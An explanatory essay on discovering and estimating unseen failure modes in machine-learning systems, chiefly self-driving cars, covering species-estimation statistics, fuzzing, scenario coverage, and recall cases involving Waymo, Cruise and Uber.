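The company can't look at every kilometre, so it needs a rule for which moments to save. A rule that saves low-confidence detections would miss the towed car if the detector was confident. A rule that saves disagreements between the driver and the software could catch it, because the driver brakes and the software would not have. But drivers and software often disagree harmlessly, for instance about when to change lanes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the same noise in demonstrations. The background software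 also never encounters the situations that its own driving would lead to, so failures that build up over many steps may not appear in the logs.

#### Scenes from generative models

A language model could propose a towed car because its training text mentions tow trucks, much as GPT-3 suggested unusual objects for image classifiers. But a conventional simulator can run the scene only if somebody has built a model of a tow truck and programmed how a towed car moves.

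A generative world simulator is a neural network that learns from recordings to produce the next camera images in response to a car's actions. It could in principle create the scene from a one-sentence description, without anyone building a tow truck, but the objects in the scene may not behave realistically. If the simulator lets the towed car drift away from its truck, everything that follows changes, including whether there is a crash, whereas an image generator that draws a lemon without the saltshaker spoils only one picture. If the recordings contain few towed cars, the simulator is most likely to make such mistakes on the scenes the engineers need.

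### Which methods can add a missing factor

Suppose that towing affects a controller, that no engineer has listed it, and that the simulator doesn't contain it.

| Method | Can it bring in towing? |
|---|---|
| Sampling or optimising listed parameters | No, it only finds new combinations |
| Rewarding novelty in listed parameters | No |
| RoboMD's search of an embedding | No, unless a recorded run already included it |
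| RoboART's edited pictures | Yes, but only if a tester names it |
| Corrections or demonstrations on real roads | Yes, if the car meets one |
| Silent testing in customers' cars | Yes, if the rule for saving moments catches it |
| Language model proposing scenes | Yes, but the simulator must be able to run it |
| Generative world simulator | Yes, if a prompt or the training recordings include it |

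A method can record the towed car without identifying towing as the cause. The blind-spot classifier of Ramakrishnan and colleagues might flag "car facing the wrong way" because that is what the agent can observe, and a person would have to look at the recordings to see the tow truck. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) automate part of this step in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. They use imitation learning, which trains a model to copy a person's behaviour, to identify features that the person relies on and the agent lacks. If drivers slow down for some backward-facing cars and not for others, such a method could find that a tow truck explains the difference, provided that the recordings include it as a feature.

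## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unfound

Once a team has sorted its failed runs into kinds, by clustering or by hand, it has to decide whether to keep looking. If it has found forty kinds, those might be nearly all there are or only a small fraction. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest have the same problem, because their traps catch the common species repeatedly and miss many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' statistical methods to software testing. A developer can apply them to a model's failures by treating each kind of failure as a species and each observed failure as a caught insect.

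Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the information about those not yet found. A kind of failure that has occurred 20 times was almost certain to turn up, so its count provides little information about the kinds not yet found.

Suppose a company picks 100,000 scenes at random from its cars' recordings. Its detector fails in 200 of them, and reviewers sort these failures into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds occur once, six occur twice, and the other 22 occur between 3 and 20 times.

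### The chance that the next failure is new

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen kind is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

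The estimate works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary, so any of the 200 failures was equally likely to come last. The 188 that share a kind with another failure would have been repeats in that position, but the twelve that are the only ones of their kind would each have been new. The chance that the 200th failure was new is therefore about 12 in 200, and the chance for the 201st is almost the same.

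The estimate rests on only twelve kinds, so it is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%.

The 6% is a share of failures, and a company usually wants a rate per scenario. It gets this by multiplying by the failure rate:

$$\frac{200}{100{,}000} \times \frac{12}{200} = \frac{12}{100{,}000}$$

About one scene in 8,300 should therefore contain a new kind of failure. If the company repaired all 40 known kinds perfectly and broke nothing else, the failure rate would fall from one scene in 500 to roughly one in 8,300.

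The two figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a better detector fails in only 20 of the 100,000 scenes, and 6 of these failures are the only ones of their kind. The chance that its next failure is of a new kind is 30%, but it produces new kinds of failure half as often per scene as the first detector.

### A lower bound on the number of unseen kinds

An estimate called Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of kinds that the sample missed:

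$$\hat f_0 = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{12^2}{2\times 6} \approx 12$$

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The detector then has at least about 52 kinds of failure, and the company has found at most about 77% of them.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if we assume that all the rare kinds are equally common, so that each occurs λ times on average in 200 failures. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the number of kinds seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 12 kinds were seen once and 6 were seen twice, so λ is 1. The number of kinds never seen is 1/λ times the number seen once, which gives 12.

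If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the estimate. Suppose the detector has another 100 kinds of failure, each occurring 0.01 times on average in 200 failures. About 99 would stay unseen, and the one that turned up would raise f₁ from 12 to 13 and the estimate from 12 to 14. No formula can recover the other 97 or so from these data. Böhme cites a proof that Chao1 is unbiased when the unseen kinds and those seen once are about equally common, and recommends it as a lower bound otherwise.

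The two estimates together can also predict what more testing would bring. The expected number of new kinds in the next m failures is

$$\hat f_0\,(1-q^m), \qquad q=\frac{n\hat f_0}{n\hat f_0+f_1}$$

Here q is 2,400/2,412, or about 0.995. For another 200 failures, the formula gives 12 × (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), or about 7.6 new kinds. To find those 200 failures, the company would need to review another 100,000 scenes. The chance that the next failure is new would then be about 2%. This prediction is at the limit of ecologists' rule of thumb, which is not to extrapolate beyond twice the original sample.

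### Software fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each of Böhme's species is a path that an input can take through the code, together with whether the input crashes. If the fuzzer has found no crashes, every crashing input must belong to a species it hasn't found, so the next input is at most as likely to crash as it is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives an approximate upper limit on the risk of a crash even when there are no failures to count.

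Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, on an image library for a week:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

New paths became about nine times rarer between hours 12 and 24. Without these estimates, a tester would see only that the time since AFL last found a new path had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which would suggest that the search was speeding up.

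The lower bound was less reliable. The 12-hour figures imply at least 6,371 paths, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408. Chao1 is a lower bound on average for random samples, but AFL does not sample at random, because it keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further.

Böhme then ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. The estimated total was within 10% of its final value after 12 hours on four programs and after 48 hours on the other two. This is a generous test because it compares the early estimates with the total at 100 hours, which Böhme notes may be well below the true total. An XML parser provides more convincing evidence. After 100 hours, AFL had found an average of 7,656 paths in the parser, which the method estimated was 66% of the total. When Böhme extended the campaigns to 800 hours, the average rose to about 10,800,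 so the true share at 100 hours was at most 71%.

### Driving scenarios

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask whether a set of recorded drives contains every type of scenario, such as a cut-in or an emergency braking. They use the coupon collector's problem rather than Good-Turing or Chao1. The problem is to work out how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to get every player.

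The testers list the known types and how often each occurs, and add a hypothetical missing type with a probability they choose. A program then draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of recordings that would be enough to include every type in, say, 99% of the simulated collections. If the company has more recordings than that and no new type has appeared, it can stop collecting.

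In a made-up motorway dataset with 45 known types and 50,000 recordings, a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000 required 46,561 recordings, so the company could stop collecting. A type ten times rarer would require 512,982. When the missing type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation is hardly necessary, because the number is close to −ln(0.01) divided by the missing type's probability, or 46,052 in the first case.

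Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with 99% probability, no missing type is as common as one in 10,000, but their calculation shows only that any one such type would have turned up with 99% probability. If ten such types existed, the chance that at least one was still missing would be about 9%. The criterion also doesn't estimate how many types are missing, and they admit that the probability is difficult to choose in advance. Good-Turing avoids that choice by using the data to estimate the total probability of all missing types.

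Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method on drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort the scenes into categories, varying the number of categories. For a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000 and a 95% threshold, the number of recordings needed was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The 9,841 training scenes would therefore be complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128 or 253.

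Roßberg and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier finding by Hauer and colleagues that the number of types doesn't matter. But Hauer and colleagues found this only when the missing type was rarer than all the known ones, so the conflict is smaller than it sounds. Finer categories include some that are rarer still, and those determine the result. The network also assigns every scene to the nearest of a fixed number of categories, so a towed car would go into an existing category and the program would never record a new one.

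### Rare behaviour of language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem that a company may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then receive billions. They begin with a behaviour that somebody has named, such as giving instructions for making a particular dangerous chemical. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour, which may be far below 1% but is rarely zero. They then use extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities.

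Each request has some probability of producing a failure. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" finds that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has 1.8%. The values of −ln Q are about 8 and 4, so if they keep halving, the next two should be about 2 and 1. These correspond to failure probabilities of 14% for the worst request in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000.

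Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 test requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests was too low 72% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme values to forecast the risk from untested requests.

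This approach can predict a failure that never occurred in testing, but only if the behaviour is on the developer's list. Good-Turing needs no such list, but it estimates only the probability that something new will happen, not what it will be.

### Searching is not sampling

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that the failures found are a random sample of those that occur in operation, but most methods for finding failures violate this assumption by design. If a search generates several variations of every failure it finds, no kind occurs only once, and the estimated chance that the next failure is a new kind is zero. If another search of the same detector discards any failure similar to an earlier one, every kind occurs exactly once, and the estimate is 100%.

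Böhme allows a fuzzer to be biased if the bias stays fixed, but the estimates hold only for inputs that this fuzzer can generate, in the proportions it generates them. If a simulator has three variables, a low estimate means that few new kinds of failure remain within those variables. It doesn't cover the towed car, which lies outside them.

Estimation is also harder when a search learns as it goes, because its chance of finding a given error changes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analyse this effect in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that it still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

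A company can get around this by using the search to find failures and a separate random sample of real driving to estimate how many kinds remain. Each encounter in the sample has to count once, however many images it spans. If the software misses one towed car in 144 consecutive updates, counting each update as a failure would make a kind seen once look like one seen 144 times, and the estimate would be too low. A confident error that no reviewer checks never enters the sample as a failure, so the estimate of 12 unseen kinds excludes any that the review process can't detect.

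### Splitting and merging clusters

Biologists disagree about species too. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Kinds of failure have even less of a natural boundary, and the estimates depend almost entirely on the smallest groups. The table shows what happens to the company's 200 failures if the reviewers change their minds about a single group, or about two in the last row but one:

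| Change | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next failure is new | Unseen kinds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 12 |
| Split a group of 20 into 10 and 10 | 41 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 12 |
| Split a group of 10 into 9 and 1 | 41 | 13 | 6 | 6.5% | 14 |
| Split a group of 2 into 1 and 1 | 41 | 14 | 5 | 7% | 20 |
| Merge two groups of 1 | 39 | 10 | 7 | 5% | 7 |
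| Split a group of 20 into 20 groups of 1 | 59 | 32 | 6 | 16% | 85 |

Splitting a large group in half doesn't change the lower bound, but a disagreement about two photographs raises it from 12 to 20. The Good-Turing estimate changes less because it depends on f₁ rather than f₁².

Many clustering methods can't supply these counts. Spotlight requires a minimum total weight, SliceLine requires a minimum number of inputs, and DASH drops isolated mistakes. If a method never returns a group of one, f₁ is zero and the estimate is 0% however many kinds are missing. The reviewers need a rule that can put a single failure in its own group, and they should choose it before they see the counts. One sensible rule treats two failures as the same kind if the same repair would fix both.

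### A changing world

Even a perfect random sample covers only the conditions it was collected in. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. Likewise, if all 100,000 scenes come from the summer, the 6% leaves out every failure that occurs only in snow. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

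The same thing happened in the fuzzing experiments. In the campaign on the image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, but AFL then found many more, which no one could have predicted from the earlier counts. Böhme explains that such jumps can occur when a fuzzer happens to generate the exact code that marks a valid file and so gets into a part of the program it couldn't reach before.

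Driving conditions also change after the test ends, as new kinds of vehicle appear and the company enters new countries. Retraining the model to fix the 40 known kinds of failure may create others, so the company would need a new sample to estimate how many kinds the retrained model has.

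## Whether the methods find factors nobody had listed

An estimate that twelve kinds of failure remain unseen doesn't tell a company what they are. Suppose one of them is towing, and towing is on nobody's test plan. A search method can bring it to the engineers' attention only if five conditions hold:

1. Towed cars occur in the data, or something can generate them.
2. The embedding separates them from ordinary cars.
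3. Someone or something can supply the true answer for them.
4. Someone or something can put into words what they have in common.
5. The claim that the model fails on them survives a test on new inputs.

The factor stays hidden if any of these five conditions fails. If each condition held for 80% of unlisted factors, independently of the others, a method would find about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). But the conditions probably tend to fail together, because embeddings represent rare things poorly and people have fewer words for them.

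Sometimes nobody can supply the true answers. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, give the example of community health centres that train a model on their own patient records. A few of the patients with a cough and shortness of breath have lung cancer, but the centres can't afford the CT scanner needed to diagnose it, so their records list these patients under asthma or pneumonia. Neither a search of the records nor another doctor reading them would identify the cancer patients, because nothing in the records sets them apart and the recorded diagnoses contain the same mistake as the model's predictions.

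Their method adds new measurements instead. If a model still performs poorly however much data it gets, the method takes this as a sign of a possible hidden class and tests candidate measurements, such as a CT scan, on some of the patients. With eight candidates and a budget of 240 measurements, an even split would test each candidate on 30 patients. One version of the method works in three rounds of 80 measurements and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round, so the best candidate is tested on 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 patients. This can add a column that the data never had, but only if someone lists that measurement as a candidate. The method also assumes that the model's confident predictions are right, so it can find a hidden class only among known unknowns.

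### Why planted blind spots are weak evidence

Experimenters can plant a blind spot only in a group whose members they can label. A method that recovers half of the planted blind spots has therefore found groups that nobody pointed out to it, but this doesn't show that it can find factors nobody had listed. Plumb and colleagues built every SpotCheck blind spot from a fixed list of features. On CelebA, Konforti and colleagues used one recorded attribute, sex, as the label to predict and others to define the two known weak groups, one of blond men and the other of women with heavy makeup.

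A planted factor therefore occurs in the data often enough to measure, has true answers and has a name. The experimenters have also checked that the model fails on it. The benchmark tests only whether the embedding separates the group well enough for the algorithm to find it, while an unlisted factor may fail any of these five conditions.

Suppose a model has 20 blind spots, and existing annotations describe 12 of them. A method that finds 9 of the 12 has a measured recall of 75%. It might find any number of the other eight, from none to all, so its recall over all 20 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

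There is some reason to expect a figure towards the lower end, at least for methods that use CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned images, and people probably mention the same things in captions that they record as attributes, so its embeddings should be best at separating groups that people already describe. The tested model's own activations don't depend on captions, so methods that use them may have less of this bias.

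GESD, the GH-ESD benchmark, avoids part of the problem because its groups come from real errors. But Zhang and colleagues explain that they corrected all the other predictions to keep the evaluation on predefined slices and away from "open-world unknown errors", which are the errors an unlisted factor would cause.

### Three claims of discovery

Beat the Machine probably has the strongest case for having found factors nobody had listed, since its workers could submit any page on the web. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to know, among other things, whether the model missed a kind of hate speech that its builders had not considered. Their test with a second model suggests that the workers' pages form coherent groups, but the 2011 paper doesn't identify those groups or report what the builders had considered. The second model's training and test pages also came from the same hunt. A fresh test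 would be to name a group, such as hatred toward dwarves, gather pages of that kind without looking at the model's scores, and count how many the model misses.

Konforti and colleagues claim that CB-SLICE finds "previously unknown" failure modes, meaning slices that match neither of the known weak groups in a dataset. They assess these slices only qualitatively because there is no ground truth to compare them with. For the land birds that the model wrongly predicted to be "medium size", their evidence is a count of labels showing that almost every medium-sized bird with a lake in the background is a water bird. This explains how the model could have learned the shortcut, but it doesn't measure the model's errors on new pictures. A test on new land birds would compare the model's error rate on those it predicts to be medium-sized with its error rate on the others.

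"Medium size" was also on the list of concepts that Konforti and colleagues gave the model, so only its connection to the errors was new. The handwritten 3 that a model misreads as a 2 comes closer to an unlisted factor, because Konforti and colleagues suggest that certain ways of writing a 3 resemble a 2 to the model. But the list in this case contains only the digits and the colour red, so the method could not describe the handwriting style responsible.

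GH-ESD does better at testing on fresh data, at least for the hypotheses that come from the language model's general knowledge, because the photographs played no part in suggesting them. For the hypotheses drawn from captions, the same photographs may have both suggested the weakness and confirmed it. When Zhang and colleagues applied the description of partly hidden bicycles to the COCO training set, they measured the benefit of retraining, not the original detector's error rate on the matching photographs. Gao and colleagues checked more directly by testing AdaVision's descriptions on new photographs.

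None of the three papers compares its discoveries with a list that engineers had written beforehand, so they can't show whether any of the factors they found were unlisted.

### Eight documented failures

Failures of real systems are another kind of evidence. Car makers must report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Because the companies write them, the reports are a better source for what happened than for what the engineers had anticipated. They also don't describe any trial of the search methods, so we can only infer whether a method would have caught one of these failures.

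| Failure | When | Had people foreseen the factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle (Waymo) | 2023 | Nothing suggests that they had |
| Bus whose rear section hid its front (Cruise) | 2023 | Probably the type of bus, but not the sequence of events |
| Chest drains in X-rays | Reported by 2020 | Radiologists knew of them, but the labels left them out |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk (Uber) | 2018 | Anyone could have, but the design left it out |
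| Gates and chains (Waymo) | 2022–2024 | Yes, before the regulator's investigation |
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | 2025 | Yes, the software already stopped for them |
| Flooded road (Waymo) | 2026 | Yes, the car detected the water |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | 2026 | Almost certainly |

#### Factors that may have been on no list

A real case like the towed car occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a Waymo automated car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo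 describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and calls such encounters exceptionally rare.

Including "towing" in the test plan might not have been enough. According to Waymo, the problem arose when the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was at a steep steering angle, which kept the vehicle at an angle instead of in line behind the truck. A simulated car directly behind its tow truck would probably have caused no trouble, so a method would have had to describe the factor quite precisely to be useful.

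The hardest condition to meet here is probably occurrence, because the configuration is so rare. The true answer is available automatically within seconds, because the software can compare where it expected a vehicle to go with where it went. Even a car that passed such a pickup safely in another lane could have recorded repeated wrong predictions. A search of Waymo's logs for persistent prediction errors would therefore probably have found the problem if any of its cars had encountered a similar pickup before. Waymo doesn't mention whether one had.

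The Cruise failure also involved prediction. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explains that the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

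The software tracked the two sections separately, so the engineers had probably thought about articulated buses. They seem to have missed the sequence in which the rear section hides the front and the bus then slows close to the car, all within a few seconds. A test plan that lists "articulated bus" as a vehicle type could include hundreds of runs without this sequence.

Clustering single camera images probably wouldn't have helped either, since each image would show an ordinary bus and the mistake was about its movement. A search of prediction errors would have had a better chance, but only ten weeks to find the fault before the crash. Cruise had introduced it in a software release on 12 January, so tests of the previous version would not have revealed it.

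#### Factors that people knew about

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit, and the car was approaching at 45 mph on its second loop of an established test route.

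Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph a car covers about 113 metres in that time, and hard braking would stop it in about 35 metres. But according to the findings that Streetsblog (2019) quoted, the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and could not predict her path. The investigators concluded that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

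Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain many such pedestrians, anyone can label them, and a test is easy to stage. The changing classifications would also have been a useful signal, since a rule that flagged any object given several different labels within a few seconds would probably have picked out earlier cases. Reviewing the design's assumptions, as Conrad and Schildbach did for their motorway planner, might have been quicker still.

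Chest drains are a similar case. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' work on hidden stratification helped make them a well-known example. Radiologists know what a drain looks like, but the training labels recorded only the disease. All five conditions probably hold. Drains are common in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and a model that relies on them has to represent them in its activations. The diagnoses supply the true answers, radiologists' reports contain words such as "tube", and a hospital can count the collapsed lungs that the model misses in new patients without a drain. *Domino* and several later methods recover this kind of failure, but their designers already knew about it, so the results don't show that the methods would have found it first.

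Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA listed seven of these collisions in a request to the company in May 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo writes that it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation. Waymo released the final update in November 2024, 23 months after the first collision on NHTSA's list. It doesn't say when it found the problem, so it may have learned about it from the early collisions.

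In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software already had a feature to avoid getting in the way of buses. An August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it then sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move. The fault appeared only when school buses and the existing feature were combined with the new prediction method.

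The recalls from 2026 also concern familiar conditions. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Searching the detector's errors would have missed this failure because the detector was right. To find it, a method would have to judge the car's actions, and the oracle would have to mark slowing down as inadequate.

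The other recall covers construction zones. In six events in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in the May events the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or may have failed to recognise the zone. A single "construction zone" entry on a test plan would have covered at least two different failures, and fixing one did not fix the other.

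Only the towed pickup and perhaps the bus look like factors that nobody had written down. But recall reports are a biased sample, because they have to describe the defect and so are less likely to include failures that nobody can put into words.

### Fixed lists or open search

With a fixed list, everyone knows in advance what the tests cover. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that a weak slice is more useful if it matches a condition that safety experts care about, and that developers can act on it because they know what data to collect. It isn't always clear what the images in a cluster share, so developers may not know what to collect. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that standards and research on AI in cars, aircraft and trains mostly use the operational design domain to judge how complete data is. A company with 162 slices on its list can give an auditor the error rate on each. If an open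 search finds nothing, the company can't tell whether the model has no weak slices or the search missed them.

A list also lets people count events over time. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed a bus with the stop arm out. They noticed the rise without needing a cluster or description because somebody was already counting these events.

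The main objection to relying on a list of factors is that its writers must anticipate every type of systematic error, as Plumb and colleagues point out. They add that recorded attributes are much less common in practice than in research datasets. Longer lists can still miss important groups. On GESD, HiBug2 produced 183 slices with one tag, 713 with two and 2,770 with three, but still missed 29% of the groups that the researchers had defined. A list can also give people too much confidence, because a model can pass every test on it even if the list is incomplete.

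The recalls are stronger evidence for testing from a list than the research papers are. In most of the eight cases, the factor was familiar, and the developers needed to test it more thoroughly or decide what the system should do about it. But the case for open search is that it can find failures nobody has described, and recalls are bound to undercount those. The two approaches also work well in sequence. When an open search or an accident reveals a factor such as "towed at an angle", the company can add it to the list and test it again after every software release.

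### Whether a language model's suggestion is new

Most of GH-ESD's performance comes from weaknesses that a language model lists from general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues write that these typically correspond to known sources of visual difficulty. A sceptic could conclude that the language model discovers nothing and only retrieves what people already know, since people wrote the text it learned from and any engineer would list "bicycle at night".

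Even the hypotheses that GH-ESD takes from the data depend partly on the language model, which supplies the attributes that the captions describe. The captions mostly add new values for these attributes, such as "hidden by a car" for "what hides the object", and are less likely to add an attribute that the language model didn't supply. Zhang and colleagues introduced this guidance because captions without it were too varied and noisy. The guidance probably makes the captions easier to use but less likely to reveal an unexpected factor.

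The opposing argument is that "unlisted" is always relative to somebody's list. Tow truck drivers had seen vehicles towed at odd angles long before any automated car hit one, but the factor could still have been new to the engineers. A suggestion can also lead to a new fact even if the factor is old. Many people have noticed that some dumpsters look like trucks, but nobody could have recorded that a particular detector confuses the two until that detector had been built and tested.

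For safety, it matters whether the factor was missing from the test plan, not whether anybody had thought of it. A language model asked how pedestrians cross roads would almost certainly mention crossing away from a crosswalk. Nobody would call that a discovery, but the design of the Uber car left it out. The sceptic's objection is serious when the claim is that a method discovers factors people could not have listed. A language model is an unlikely source for a property of the image signal that affects only neural networks, because hardly anyone has written about such properties.

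It is harder to test whether a language model could have suggested the towed pickup, because the training text of later models may include the recall report Waymo submitted in February 2024 or news about it. A fair test would need a model whose training text ends before the collisions of December 2023.

Testing whether a method adds anything to the engineers' list would be easier. Before anyone runs the method, the engineers would write down and date a list of every factor they plan to test. People who don't know the list would then check each of the method's suggestions on new inputs. Suppose the method returns 100 suggestions, 60 of them are real weaknesses, and 55 of those are already on the list. The method has found five unlisted factors, but its benchmark score could be the same if all 60 had been on the list.
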